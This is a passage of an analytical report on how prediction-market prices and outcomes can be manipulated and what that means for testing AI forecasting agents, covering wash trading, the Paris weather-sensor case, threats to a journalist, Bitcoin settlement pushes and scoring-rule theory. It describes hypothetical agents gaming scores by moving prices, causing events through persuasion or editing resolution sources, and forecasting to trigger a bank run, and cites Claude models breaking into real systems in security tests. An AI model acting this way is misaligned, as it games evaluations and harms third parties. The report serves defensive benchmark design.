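| Type of market | Shock reversed after a week | Shock reversed in other markets | p-value of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traded in the previous 24 hours | 51% | 19% | 0.041 |
| Same question also on Metaculus | 47% | 23% | 0.096 |
| More traders than the median | 33% | 17% | 0.056 |
| More comments than the median | 31% | 16% | 0.071 |
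| More total volume than the median | 31% | 19% | 0.191 |

All five differences are in the expected direction, but only the one for recent trading is significant at the 5% level, and it would not be after correcting for five comparisons. Busy markets also tend to have more traders and comments, so the experiment cannot show which of these features protects a price.

Manifold later introduced Sweepcash, a currency that users could exchange for dollars. Rasooly and Rozzi repeated the experiment in 110 Sweepcash markets, this time moving prices by 4 points at an average cost of $15.72. The gap between the two groups shrank substantially but was still visible on each of the six days they tracked every market. Among markets with recent trading, the reversal was 43% with Sweepcash and 51% with mana. Real money therefore did not clearly make prices harder to manipulate, although the sample was small.

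### Do the results apply to Kalshi and Polymarket?

Prices on Kalshi and Polymarket probably recover faster than prices on Manifold, at least in busy markets. A program sets Manifold's prices and changes them only when someone trades. Kalshi and Polymarket use order books, so traders there can restore the midpoint just by posting new bids and asks. Traders in the mana experiment also had little to gain from correcting the shocks, because Rasooly and Rozzi excluded any market that would have cost more than 200 mana, or $2, to move by 5 points.

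According to Michigan Public's *What a fake poll reveals about worries around prediction markets* (2026), Kalshi studied a trader who spent more than $1 million on its exchange backing Spencer Pratt in the primary for mayor of Los Angeles, and says the money moved the odds for only nine seconds. This is one example, chosen by a company with an interest in the result.

The price in a large market can still be badly wrong for a moment. DL News reports that on 25 October 2024, a Polymarket user bought $3 million of contracts on Donald Trump winning the presidential election. There were so few sell orders that the price briefly reached 99 cents. Rasooly and Rozzi's model predicts that a shock of a given size would last longer in a high-value market, because reversing it would cost more. Other traders might also assume that anyone who bets so much knows something. But wealthy and professional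 traders have more reason to watch such markets.

Many other markets on these exchanges are thinly traded enough for the Manifold results to be relevant. The markets in the mana experiment had 27 traders on average when Rasooly and Rozzi placed their bets. On Polymarket, 80% of markets on the 2026 congressional elections had fewer than 100 participating accounts, according to ACDC's *A Handful of Bettors Are Setting the Odds on the 2026 Midterms*. Ten accounts generated 17% of the total volume. In 87% of the markets, people had bet less than $10,000 or a very small number of traders held most of the bets.

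*Price Dislocations, News Citations, and Epistemic Leverage on Polymarket* (Ibrahim and Zaki, 2026) estimates how much money it takes to move a price, using 173.7 million trades to calculate how far prices usually moved for each dollar of net buying or selling. A 5-point move typically went with about $22,000 of net trading in one direction, ranging from about $5,000 in the least prominent fifth of markets to $57,000 in the most prominent fifth. These estimates cover only the 43% of contracts for which the relationship was clear, and a deliberate attempt to move the price might cost more or less.

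Ibrahim and Zaki also found 44,976 occasions in 2024 and 2025 when unusually one-sided trading moved a price by at least 5 points. They do not treat these as manipulation, since real news can cause the same pattern. Still, some traders may want to move prices for reasons unrelated to AI, and their bets could accidentally distort an AI test. *Midterm elections shaping up as big business for gamblers* (Levy, 2026) reports that officials worry large bets could affect fundraising or discourage people from voting.

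### Wash trading makes quiet markets look busy

A market can have high trading volume without many people checking its price. In a wash trade, one person trades between their own accounts, or partners trade back and forth, which raises volume without changing anyone's real position. In *Network-Based Detection of Wash Trading*, Sirolly, Ma and colleagues (2026) looked for groups of Polymarket accounts that repeatedly closed their positions and traded mainly with one another. They estimate that wash trades made up nearly 25% of all volume up to October 2025, with shares of 45% in sports markets and 17% in election markets. The overall weekly share peaked at nearly 60% in December 2024, fell below 5% by May 2025, and rose to about 20% by early October.

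One likely motive for wash trading is that traders expected Polymarket to reward active users with a new cryptocurrency. At the time of the study, Polymarket charged no trading fees and did not check users' identities, so wash trades were cheap and easy to hide.

Estimates vary widely because nobody can confirm which trades are fake. *Whether Is Not When* (2026) applied the same method to its own selection of markets and flagged 13.8% of the contracts traded. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe excluded buyers who dealt mostly with a few partners, and those buyers accounted for 3.9% of the money spent. Dubach counted only trades in which one trader was on both sides and rapid reversals between two accounts. The median share across 600 markets was about 1%, but it reached 22% in one.

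Foresight Arena chooses its questions partly by trading volume, so someone could use wash trades to get a thinly traded market into the test and then move its price cheaply. Wash trades can also change the last traded price, but they don't change the midpoint unless they use up other people's bids or asks.

### How a moved price creates a false edge

Suppose the true chance of an event is 0.60, and both the agent's forecast and the market price are 0.60. The agent has no edge. If someone pushes the recorded price down to 0.46, the agent's expected edge becomes:

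(0.46 − 0.60)² − (0.60 − 0.60)² = 0.0196

This is about 0.02, the edge Nechepurenko and Shuvalov use as their main example of skill worth detecting, but the agent's forecast is no better than before. Pushing the price up to 0.74 would have the same effect, so the manipulator does not need to know the outcome. If someone did this on every question, the false edge would have an 80% chance of passing the usual test for statistical significance after about 300 questions.

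Even occasional manipulation could matter. Moving one of the seven prices in each Foresight Arena round by 14 points would add 0.0028 to the agent's average edge, about as much as GPT-5's lead over the market in Prophet Arena. If a tester recorded a price of 0.99 for an event with a 60% chance, that one question would add 0.152 to an accurate agent's total, more than moving all seven prices in a round by 14 points.

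Ibrahim and Zaki's figures suggest that moving a price by 14 points takes roughly $61,000 of trading in a typical market and $14,500 in one of the least prominent fifth, if the price moves in proportion to the money traded. Pushing Yes from 60 cents to 46 means buying No at an average of 47 cents when it is worth 40. A manipulator who holds these contracts until resolution can expect to lose about 15% of the money, or $9,000 in the typical market and $2,200 in the less prominent one. Faking an edge of 0.02 across 350 typical markets would cost more than $3 million, but distorting a handful of the least prominent ones might cost less than an advertising campaign.

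A similar scheme may already have occurred on Polymarket. In 2024, the exchange ran a side market that paid out according to the price in its main presidential election market. Protos' *Did a Polymarket trader rig election odds for a side bet?* reports that users accused wealthy traders of placing large sell orders in the main market to win $4 million in the side market. Nobody has proved the accusation, but the side market did give traders a reason to move the main market's price. A test that records the price at an announced deadline gives entrants a similar incentive.

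### Misled agents and inflated accounts

Moving the price can also make the agents' forecasts worse. In the table below, the true chance is always 0.60. The third column shows how much the agent's mistake adds to its expected Brier score.

| What happens | Agent's forecast | Added to expected Brier score | Expected edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody moves the price | 0.60 | 0 | 0 |
| The price is 0.46, but the agent ignores it | 0.60 | 0 | +0.0196 |
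| The agent goes halfway towards a price of 0.46 | 0.53 | 0.0049 | +0.0147 |
| The agent copies a price of 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.0196 | 0 |
| The agent copies 0.46, but the price returns to 0.60 before testers record it | 0.46 | 0.0196 | −0.0196 |

An agent that moves its forecast halfway towards the false price makes the forecast worse, but its edge over the market rises from zero to 0.0147. Testers who looked only at the edge would think the agent had improved. An entrant could also move the price while its rivals are forecasting, then let it recover before the deadline, which would hurt any rival that copied the price.

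Teaching agents to distrust prices also has a drawback. *Manipulation and (mis)trust in prediction markets* (Choo, Kaplan and Zultan, 2021) reports an experiment in which people used market prices to make decisions. When they suspected manipulation, they relied too little on the prices and chose worse policies, even if nobody was manipulating the market. An AI agent that became equally suspicious would ignore useful information most of the time.

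In trading tests, someone may be able to inflate an account much more cheaply. Prediction Arena values contracts at the current bid. Suppose an agent holds 2,000 Yes contracts in a thin market where the highest bid is $0.40 and the lowest ask is $0.56. Someone then bids $0.54 for ten contracts. If the tester multiplies the highest bid by the number of contracts, the agent's holding gains $280, although the bidder has risked only $5.40. On Kalshi, only half a percentage point, or about $50, separated second and third place in Prediction Arena. There is no sign that anyone manipulated those results. Testers could prevent the problem by valuing each holding at what it would sell for across all the bids in the order book, or by waiting until every contract resolves.

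### Protecting the recorded price

Averaging the price over time makes brief manipulation almost useless. If someone holds a price 14 points too low for one hour, the 24-hour average falls by only 0.6 points, and the false edge shrinks from 0.0196 to about 0.00003. A median would be even harder to shift, because the manipulator would have to distort the price for about half the day.

But a long average includes old prices, so an agent can beat it by copying a newer one. If news raises an event's chance from 50% to 70% at midday, the day's average price is 0.60, and an agent that copies the latest price has an expected edge of 0.01. Averaging over only the last hour would reduce this problem and still remove brief spikes. It would not help in markets like Manifold's, where a single trade can move the price for weeks.

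Testers can also record the price at a random, unannounced moment. If the moment can fall at any time in 24 hours, an hour of manipulation has a one in 24 chance of affecting it, and the expected false edge is about 0.0008. This is much better than using a known deadline but not as good as averaging. To keep the price close in time to the forecasts, testers could wait until all forecasts are in and then choose a random minute from the hour before the deadline.

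A minimum trading volume excludes some of the markets that are cheapest to manipulate, but wash traders can get around it. A better rule would require a minimum amount of money in the order book near the current price and recent trading by many separate accounts. Manipulators can fake these too, but with more effort. Strict rules also leave testers with fewer questions. ACDC's *Gambling on Democracy* (2026) found that the 50 busiest of 470 congressional races attracted 95% of Kalshi's volume and 75% of Polymarket's. A tester who used only those races would struggle to find the 350 independent questions needed to detect an edge of 0.02.

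Using prices from several exchanges makes manipulation more expensive. If someone moves the price by 14 points on one of two exchanges, the average moves by 7 points and the false edge falls to 0.0049. With three exchanges, the median would hardly change. Traders can also profit by buying on the cheaper exchange and selling on the more expensive one, which helps correct the price but may briefly spread the distortion. This defence works only when the exchanges list the same question with the same resolution rules.

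The law may deter some manipulators, though enforcement is harder when traders are anonymous. DeFi Rate's *Prediction Market Odds Are Shaping Political Narratives, Raising Manipulation Questions* quotes Mike Selig, chair of the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission, as saying the regulator would consider action against anyone who artificially drives up a price.

Testers can avoid the false edge by using scores that ignore the price, such as the Brier score or FutureEval's comparison with professional forecasters. They need the price to find out whether an agent forecasts better than the market, but not to rank agents that answer the same questions, because the market's error is the same for every agent and cancels when they compare two edges. Even if the score ignores the price, someone who moves it can still mislead agents that read it, so testers who supply a price should give every agent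 the same average of recent prices.

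## Could an AI agent change the outcome it is scored on?

An AI agent could change an outcome that depends on something small, such as one sensor, one news report or the price of an asset over a few seconds. People appear to have tried to manipulate all three to win bets on Polymarket. Proper scoring rules do not prevent this, because they reward a forecaster for making an event more predictable as well as for predicting it.

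### The temperature at Charles de Gaulle airport

In April 2026, Polymarket listed daily contracts on the highest temperature in Paris and settled them with readings from one weather station at Charles de Gaulle airport. The readings jumped by 4°C on the evening of 6 April and by 5°C on the evening of 15 April, setting the day's high both times, according to Insurance Journal's *France Probes Weather Data Tampering After Surge in Polymarket Bets* (2026). On 15 April, the reading had reached 18.8°C in the late afternoon and fallen to 16.9°C before it rose to 21.9°C in 12 minutes.

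Kennedy, Courbebaisse and Baudier Kim report in *France investigates suspected tampering with weather sensors after Polymarket bets* that one user won $14,000 on 6 April by betting on 22°C. NPR's *French police probe suspected weather device tampering after odd Polymarket bet* (2026) reports that on 15 April a trader called xX25Xx bet $119 that the temperature would pass about 18°C and made a $21,398 profit. These figures imply a price of about half a cent per contract, so traders thought the bet had almost no chance of winning. The bet was 20 times the trader's usual size, and no other weather station in the area recorded the jump in temperature. The trader later deleted the account.

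The French weather service, Météo-France, inspected the station and filed a complaint about tampering. Weather enthusiasts suggested that someone had used a lighter or a battery-powered hairdryer, but nobody has confirmed the cause or shown that the winning traders were responsible. The cybercrime unit of the Paris prosecutor's office opened an investigation on 4 May, according to *Promotion of illegal gambling services* (2026) by ANJ, the French gambling regulator. The authorities do not appear to have announced any arrests.

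Polymarket's contracts on the temperature in Paris depended on a thermometer that someone could apparently reach, so a bettor might have changed the reading without changing the city's temperature. On 19 April, Polymarket switched to a station at Le Bourget airport, but the outcome still depended on a single site.

Such tampering would also distort the scores of honest agents. An agent that gave the winning outcome a 0.5% chance on 15 April would have received a Brier score of 0.99 on that question, almost the worst possible. Weather contracts are a particular concern because they made up most of the settled positions in Prediction Arena's Kalshi test.

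### Threats over a news report

On 10 March 2026, an Iranian missile exploded in a forested area near Beit Shemesh, Israel. Emanuel Fabian, the military correspondent of the *Times of Israel*, reported that it had hit open ground. Polymarket had a contract on whether Iran would strike Israel that day, and under its rules intercepted missiles did not count. People who had bet on No therefore needed Fabian to write that only fragments of an intercepted missile had landed.

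Fabian (2026), in *Gamblers trying to win a bet on Polymarket*, describes how bettors pressed him to change a report. Several people wrote to ask for a correction, politely at first. Someone circulated a fake screenshot in which he appeared to promise one. Another bettor offered one of his colleagues a share of the winnings for persuading him to change the report. A man calling himself Haim then sent Fabian death threats, gave details about Fabian's family, and said Fabian was about to make him and others lose $900,000. Fabian did not change the report and went to the police. Polymarket said it had banned the accounts involved.

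More than $14 million had been bet on the 10 March contract by the time Fabian wrote about it. Only about $200,000 was at stake at the end of 10 March, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The two figures may measure different things, but they suggest that much of the betting took place after the missile had landed, while people argued over how to describe it. By then, traders were forecasting how the exchange would interpret its own rules rather than whether an attack would happen, so a good forecast of the war was little help.

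### Trading to decide the outcome

The best measurements of outcome manipulation come from a Polymarket contract on Bitcoin. A Yes share pays $1 if Bitcoin's price is higher at the end of a five-minute period than at the start. A trader who holds Yes shares can therefore try to win by buying Bitcoin just before the period ends.

*Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Dai, Jia and Yu, 2026) compares trading on Binance, the largest cryptocurrency exchange, before and after Polymarket launched the contract in February 2026. After the launch, the imbalance between buying and selling in the last ten seconds of each period rose by about 50%. The increase was about 3.9 times larger when the contract was close to 50–50 and a small price change could decide the result. In those close cases, about a quarter of the price movement reversed within ten seconds, whereas the effect of real news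 would have lasted longer.

Dai and colleagues classified the 10% of periods with the most unusual bursts of trading, about 1,600 periods, as manipulated. A side with at least a 90% chance of winning just before the end lost 1% of the time in ordinary periods, but 34% of the time in periods classified as manipulated when the burst went against it. A typical period had about $3.15 million of Bitcoin trading on Binance and only about 105,000 one-dollar contracts on Polymarket, so a small prediction market can give traders a reason to disturb a much larger market.

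They also identified 821 accounts, out of roughly 243,000, that made $8.2 million in the manipulated periods and broke even in the others. This is weaker evidence because they selected the accounts by profit and could not observe anyone's intentions, so some of the owners may have just been lucky.

Polymarket largely solved the problem in August 2026 by starting to settle the contract on an average price, which from 14 August covered the last 60 seconds. A push in the last ten seconds then had only a sixth of its former effect. Using the same method, Dai and colleagues identified 921 accounts that had made $7.4 million from manipulated periods in the 79 days before the change. In the 79 days after it, the same accounts made $8,000. Lucky traders would have earned less the second time anyway, but the bursts of trading on Binance also largely disappeared, which luck can't explain. Longer contracts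 also seem to be safer, since the increase in last-minute trading was only about 7% for Polymarket's 15-minute contract.

### Insiders and AI companies

Other traders appear to have profited from knowing an outcome early. American prosecutors have charged a soldier who allegedly turned $33,000 into more than $400,000 by betting on the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro (Tupikova, 2026, *Polymarket Referred Dozens of Its Own Traders to the Justice Department*). Polymarket said it was increasing its monitoring after the arrest (ABC News, 2026, *After soldier allegedly wins $400,000 betting on Maduro's capture*). Israel has indicted a military reservist and a civilian for allegedly using classified information to bet ahead of the June 2025 war with Iran.

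*Ballon d'Or organizer files complaint over Polymarket bets* (Halvorsen, 2026) reports a later case, in which 12 accounts made about $200,000 by betting on the exact top five for the 2026 Ballon d'Or, football's best-known individual award. The organiser filed a complaint.

Insider trading changes what a test measures, even if it does not change the outcome. When insiders trade, the price moves towards the truth in ways that public news can't explain. An agent that copies the price benefits, while an agent that forecasts well from public information falls behind the market. A developer with inside information could also put it in the agent's prompt, which would make the agent seem unusually good at forecasting.

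AI companies can have inside information about some forecasting questions and also influence the outcome. Prediction markets list questions about when a company will release its next model and which company's model will lead a public ranking on a given date. The company knows its own schedule, can bring a release forward or delay it, and can tune a model to do well on the ranking. Google DeepMind and xAI both have entries on ForecastBench, and either could decide the answer to a question about its own next release. There is no sign that either has done so, but testers can easily avoid the conflict by leaving such questions out.

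### Why honest scoring rewards interference

A forecaster that reports the true probability q of an event has an expected Brier loss of q(1 − q) (see the section on scoring). A forecaster that can influence the event can therefore improve its score either by estimating q more accurately or by moving q towards 0 or 1.

Suppose an event has a 60% chance of happening. An honest forecast of 0.6 has an expected Brier loss of 0.24. The agent could reduce its loss to zero by making the event certain and forecasting 1, or by making it impossible and forecasting 0, whichever is easier. If each point of loss avoided were worth $100 to the agent, it would gain from interfering as long as doing so cost less than $24.

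A trader has a different incentive. If an event has a 60% chance of happening, someone who holds 1,000 Yes contracts has an expected payout of $600. That payout rises by $400, to $1,000, if the event becomes certain, and falls to zero if it becomes impossible.

The table compares three ways of rewarding an agent when the market price and the true probability are both 0.60.

| Reward | Honest forecast, no interference | Agent makes the event certain and forecasts 1 | Agent makes the event impossible and forecasts 0 |
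|---|---|---|---|
| Expected Brier score (lower is better) | 0.24 | 0 | 0 |
| Expected edge over the market | 0 | 0.16 | 0.36 |
| Expected profit on 1,000 Yes contracts bought at 60 cents | $0 | $400 | −$600 |

An agent's edge over the market is the score that best exposes copying, but it also gives the greatest reward for causing surprises. If an event has a 90% chance and the market price is 0.90, preventing it improves the expected Brier score by only 0.09 but produces an edge of 0.81. An average edge of 0.02 over 350 questions adds up to 7 points, which an agent that otherwise copied the market could reach by causing nine surprises like this.

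FutureEval's peer score has a similar weakness. If every other bot gives an event a 5% chance, a bot that forecasts 99.9% and then causes the event gains about 300 points on that question. The gap between first and second place in spring 2026 was 149 points.

Sealing the forecasts does not remove an agent's incentive to change the outcome. An agent that has already submitted 0.60 can still reduce its expected loss from 0.24 to 0.16 by making the event happen. An agent that plans ahead can submit 1 and then interfere.

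### Rules that do not reward harm

*Prediction Mechanisms That Do Not Incentivize Undesirable Actions* (Shi, Conitzer and Guo, 2009) considers forecasters who can change an event's probability after they report. It looks for payment rules under which these forecasters never gain by making things worse for the organiser. The organiser must be able to say which outcomes it prefers.

A simple example shows how such a rule can work. Suppose the event is that a company launches a product on time, and the company asks an employee for a forecast. Under the Brier score, the employee could forecast 0 and sabotage the launch. If the company subtracts the Brier loss from a bonus of 1 point for an on-time launch, an honest employee's expected score is:

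q − q(1 − q) = q²

This rises with q, so the employee never gains by making the launch less likely. Honest forecasting is still the best strategy, because the bonus does not depend on the forecast. But the company must offer the bonus to everyone who could sabotage the launch, so the cost grows with the number of forecasters. Shi and colleagues prove that, in the worst case with *n* forecasters, a rule of this kind costs about *n* times as much as one that does not guard against sabotage.

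The bonus is less useful in an AI test, because the organisers usually don't want the agent to influence the outcome in either direction. An agent that raises the probability from 60% to 100% gains 0.64 points with the bonus and 0.24 without it.

No scoring rule that strictly rewards honesty can make an agent indifferent to interference in both directions. Boutilier (2011), in *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, sets out the standard result that, under such a rule, an honest forecaster's expected score must curve upwards when plotted against q. The curve is always higher at one end, or both, than at any point in between, so the forecaster can always gain by making the event certain or by making it impossible. Removing both incentives would require a flat line, which would give no reward for accuracy.

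Boutilier studies a related problem, in which the forecaster cares about a decision that depends on the forecast. A mayor will hold a ceremony in a park unless rain is likely, and the weather forecaster gets a kickback if the mayor rents a banquet hall instead. Suppose the kickback is $100, the mayor's threshold is 50% and the true chance of rain is 45%. If each Brier point is worth $1,000, forecasting 51% instead of 45% costs the forecaster $3.60 on average and brings in $100.

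The solution is to pay the forecaster an extra $100 when the mayor chooses the park, so that the decision no longer matters to the forecaster. But the mayor has to know the size of the kickback. Boutilier shows that when the mayor knows it only roughly, it is generally impossible to guarantee honesty, although the forecaster can gain only a limited amount by lying. Testers face the same difficulty with AI developers because they don't know how much a developer would gain from publicity.

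### Traders who decide the outcome

*On Manipulation in Prediction Markets When Participants Influence Outcomes Directly* (Chakraborty and Das, 2014) analyses a market in which two traders, Alice and Bob, also vote on the result. Each has a private hint about how the vote should go. Alice trades first, and Bob might trade after her. They then vote Yes or No. The contract pays $1 if both vote Yes, 50 cents if only one does, and nothing if neither does. The market uses Hanson's scoring rule, described in the section on scoring, and starts at a price of 0.5.

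Suppose the market uses the Brier score and Alice raises the price to 0.75. She will now vote Yes whatever her hint was, because that makes her trade more profitable. Bob can move the price to 1 and vote Yes, which earns him (1 − 0.75)² = 0.0625, or move it to 0.5 and vote No, which splits the votes and earns him (0.75 − 0.5)² = 0.0625. Because the two options earn him the same amount, he is willing to join Alice, and she then earns 0.25 − 0.0625 = 0.1875. If she had raised the price above 0.75, he would have earned more by voting against her.

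When Bob is likely to trade, Alice therefore sets the price at 0.75 or 0.25, depending on which way she expects him to lean. Chakraborty and Das call this collusion, although Alice and Bob never have to communicate. Her price reveals little about her hint, and both ignore their hints when they vote. The final price still matches the outcome perfectly, so a tester who checked only the market's accuracy would find nothing wrong.

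Alice sets an honest price only if Bob is unlikely to trade. In one example, she thinks there is a 75% chance that his hint favours Yes, and the chance that he will not trade has to be above 95%. Chakraborty and Das assume that Bob votes honestly whenever he does not trade, that both votes carry equal weight and that voting takes no money or effort. The model fits a small committee or a company project better than a national election. It would also fit a test in which two agents could influence the same small event.

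Some exchanges also settle disputed outcomes by vote. *Crowdsourced Outcome Determination in Prediction Markets* (Freeman, Lahaie and Pennock, 2016) proposes a system for voters who may hold contracts. Each contract pays a dollar multiplied by the share of voters who say Yes, so with ten voters, each can change its value by only 10 cents. The system also pairs each voter with another at random and pays them for agreeing. An honest voter expects other honest voters to have seen the same facts, so telling the truth makes agreement more likely.

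Suppose one of ten voters holds 1,000 contracts and can gain $100 by lying. If the facts are clear, an honest vote might match the partner's vote 95% of the time, and a lie might match it 5% of the time. Paying the voter about $111 for each match is then enough to make honesty worthwhile. If the facts are ambiguous and those chances are 60% and 40%, the payment has to be $500.

Freeman and colleagues fund these payments from trading fees. They find that realistic fees are enough if the questions are clear, each voter's stake is limited and the other voters are honest. A dispute like the one over the Beit Shemesh missile might fail the first two conditions. If one of ten voters stood to lose $900,000 and the facts were as ambiguous as in the example, the payment for a match would have to be $450,000. Paying ten honest voters would cost about $2.7 million on average, while a 2% fee on $14 million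 of bets would raise only $280,000.

### Forecasts that change events

An agent might also change an event just by forecasting it, which researchers call performative prediction. For example, if a respected forecaster predicts high inflation, people may buy goods sooner and push prices up.

Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, models this by assuming that the event's probability moves part of the way towards the forecast. If q is the probability without any influence, p is the forecast and α is the strength of the influence, the new probability is:

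αp + (1 − α)q

An agent that reports p = q leaves the probability unchanged. But Chan proves that under any strictly proper scoring rule, this is not the agent's best strategy unless q is 0, 0.5 or 1. With the Brier score and α below 0.5, the best forecast is:

p = q + α(2q − 1)/(2 − 4α)

(If the formula gives a number outside the range from 0 to 1, the best forecast is the nearer limit.)

Suppose q is 0.60 and α is 0.4. The best forecast is 0.80, which raises the event's probability to 0.68. The agent's expected loss falls from 0.24 to 0.232 because the event is more predictable, even though the forecast is 12 percentage points too high.

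Forecasts can also make an event less predictable. If a forecaster says a candidate is almost certain to win, the candidate's supporters may stay home. In Chan's model of this case, the agent does best by making its forecast less extreme than the truth.

Chan proposes paying the forecaster a fixed amount and fining it for dishonest forecasts that an audit uncovers. The forecaster then minimises its expected fine by reporting q. Adding fines to an ordinary scoring rule reduces dishonesty but never quite eliminates it. Both approaches assume that an auditor can estimate what the honest forecast would have been. Chan also notes that it is unclear how to fine an AI system. The developer could pay the fine, but that would deter only an agent that had learned to care about the developer's money.

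*Incentivizing Honest Performative Predictions with Proper Scoring Rules*, by Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), uses a different standard, under which a forecast is honest if it matches the event's probability after everyone has reacted to it. For yes-or-no events with a known limit on how strongly forecasts influence them, they prove that a scoring rule can bring the forecast that maximises the agent's expected score as close to this standard as the organiser wants. They also prove that this is impossible in general for events with three or more outcomes.

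One way to do this is to make the difference between the agent's payoffs for Yes and No grow exponentially with its forecast p, such as e²⁰ᵖ. In the example above, the agent's best forecast falls from 80% to about 63%, and the event's probability becomes about 61%, so the error shrinks from 12 percentage points to 2. But the difference in payoffs is about nine million times larger at a forecast of 90% than at 10%, so a few confident forecasts would decide any competition that used this rule.

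Accurate forecasts can be harmful. Suppose a bank has a 30% chance of failing if an agent forecasts 30%, because depositors mostly stay calm, but a 95% chance if the agent forecasts 95%, because they withdraw their money. Either forecast would be accurate, but the expected Brier loss is 0.21 for the first and 0.0475 for the second. An agent optimizing only for its score would therefore forecast 95% and cause a bank run.

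### What could an agent actually do?

Forecasts by today's test entrants probably have very little influence on outcomes. Few people would change their behaviour because of one bot among the many in FutureEval. If α is 0.01 and q is 0.60, the best forecast in Chan's model is 0.601. The influence could become much larger if newspapers, banks or governments relied on a leading AI forecaster. Testers could prevent this influence by keeping forecasts secret until the event is over. Foresight Arena's sealed forecasts do not fully prevent it, because agents reveal them after the deadline, when many of the events have yet to happen.

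Trading gives an agent more influence, but only over certain outcomes. The five-minute Bitcoin contract shows that someone can sometimes change the result by trading the underlying asset. An agent would need an account on an exchange where that asset is traded and would have to act at the right second. Prediction Arena's agents could not have done this, because they traded only on prediction markets and acted too slowly.

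Persuasion requires only a way to send messages. An agent with an email account could have sent Fabian the early requests for a correction, and could send similar ones to hundreds of journalists, officials and website editors at almost no cost. It could also write to the organisers and argue for a favourable reading of an ambiguous question. FutureX uses software to collect the answers from websites, so an agent that persuaded an editor to change one of those pages might change the official answer without the test's staff noticing.

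An agent that can run code, log in to websites or spend money could edit a public page used to resolve a question, or buy enough copies of an obscure song to move it up a chart. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests, after being told they were in a simulation. Agents can therefore affect the real world during a test even when the testers do not intend it. But those agents were carrying out hacking tasks, so the incidents do not show that an agent would interfere with an event to improve a forecasting score.

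The reports on the weather station, the threats to Fabian and the Bitcoin trades also do not identify an AI agent as the culprit. Software probably placed many of the Bitcoin trades, since a person would struggle to trade in the last ten seconds of one five-minute period after another. But that software may not have been an AI agent, because an ordinary program could carry out a strategy that a person had chosen.

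An incentive in the scoring rule also matters only if the agent responds to it. A model that receives a question and returns a probability may not respond to this incentive. The risk is greater when the instructions tell the agent to maximise a result, as Prediction Arena's instructions did for profit. It is greater still if developers train an agent by rewarding good scores on live questions while it has tools that can affect the answers. If the agent once improved its score by changing an outcome, perhaps by accident, the training would make it more likely to do so again. Training on past events does not have this effect, because the agent cannot change them.

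An agent's developer may be more likely to interfere with the outcome than the agent is. A developer can heat a temperature sensor with a hairdryer, threaten a journalist or delay a product launch, and may care a great deal about the agent's ranking.

### How much protection do small stakes give?

Changing an outcome could bring a criminal charge, but how much it would improve an agent's Brier score depends on the number of questions. If an agent makes one 60% event certain in a set of 500 equally weighted questions, its average Brier score improves by less than 0.0005. It would have to do this for about 35 such events to close the 0.017 gap between the best AI systems and the superforecasters in early 2026. In a Foresight Arena round of seven questions, making one 60% event certain would improve the average by 0.034.

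Trading tests are different because a small bet can pay a large amount. The bet on the Paris temperature returned about 180 times the stake. At the same price, the $1,500 that an agent in Prediction Arena could put into one market would have made a profit of about $270,000, if enough contracts had been for sale. In practice, a thin order book would have limited the gain. Testers could limit it further by capping the possible profit on each market as well as the stake.

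An agent may also face weaker deterrents to interference than a person does. The threat of prison deters people, but it won't affect an agent's behavior unless its training or instructions make it take the law into account. If sending another thousand emails costs a few cents, an agent whose only goal is a better score might send them for even a tiny improvement.

### Restricting tools

The most direct protection is to give agents no means of acting on the world. ForecastBench's baseline leaderboard and Prophet Arena already do this. An agent that needs to do its own research could use a search tool that returns copies of pages but cannot fill in forms, log in or send messages. The testers could record every request the agent makes and run its code on a computer with no other internet connection.

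These restrictions work only when the organisers run the agents. In FutureEval's tournaments and in Foresight Arena, developers run the agents on their own computers, and organisers can't see what other tools the agents have. A rule against interference would be hard to enforce, although organisers could withhold prizes until developers hand over their logs.

Restrictions also limit what a test can show. People who use agents for real work may want them to send emails, make purchases and trade. A test with read-only tools can measure how well such an agent forecasts, but not whether it would interfere with the outcome if it could. Testers could study that separately in a simulation, with an invented market and a fake sensor that the agent could tamper with. An agent that recognised the simulation might behave better than it would in reality, or worse if it thought its actions had no real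 effects.

### Choosing questions beyond an agent's reach

Testers can also choose events that no agent or developer could plausibly influence, such as earthquakes, national elections and official growth figures. They need to check the source of the answer as carefully as the event, because someone who can't change the weather in Paris could still tamper with the thermometer that measures it. Outcomes that depend on one person's behaviour, an obscure web page or a small count in a database are the easiest to manipulate.

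A better resolution rule can make some vulnerable questions safe. Averaging over 60 seconds protected the Bitcoin contract. For the temperature in Paris, the rule could use the median of three stations, so someone would have to tamper with at least two. It could also wait for the weather service to check its data. For news events, the rule could require several independent reports to agree, which would reduce the pressure on any one journalist.

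Exchange rules offer only partial protection. Dai and colleagues note that American law requires regulated exchanges to list only contracts that are "not readily susceptible to manipulation". But the bets on the Paris temperature were placed on Polymarket's overseas exchange, which American regulators do not supervise. ANJ says the case also showed that the exchange did not verify the identity of its French and European users. A tester who drew questions from it would therefore struggle to tell whether an entrant had bet on the outcome.

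Strict selection also slows a test down. Many of the events that are hardest to influence, such as elections and annual statistics, occur rarely, while daily temperatures and five-minute prices produce quick results steadily. A tester who needs hundreds of independent questions within a few months will be tempted to include some that a determined person or agent could change. Publishing the ranking both with and without those questions would help. If an entrant does well only on questions it could have influenced, the organisers should check how those outcomes came about before awarding a prize.
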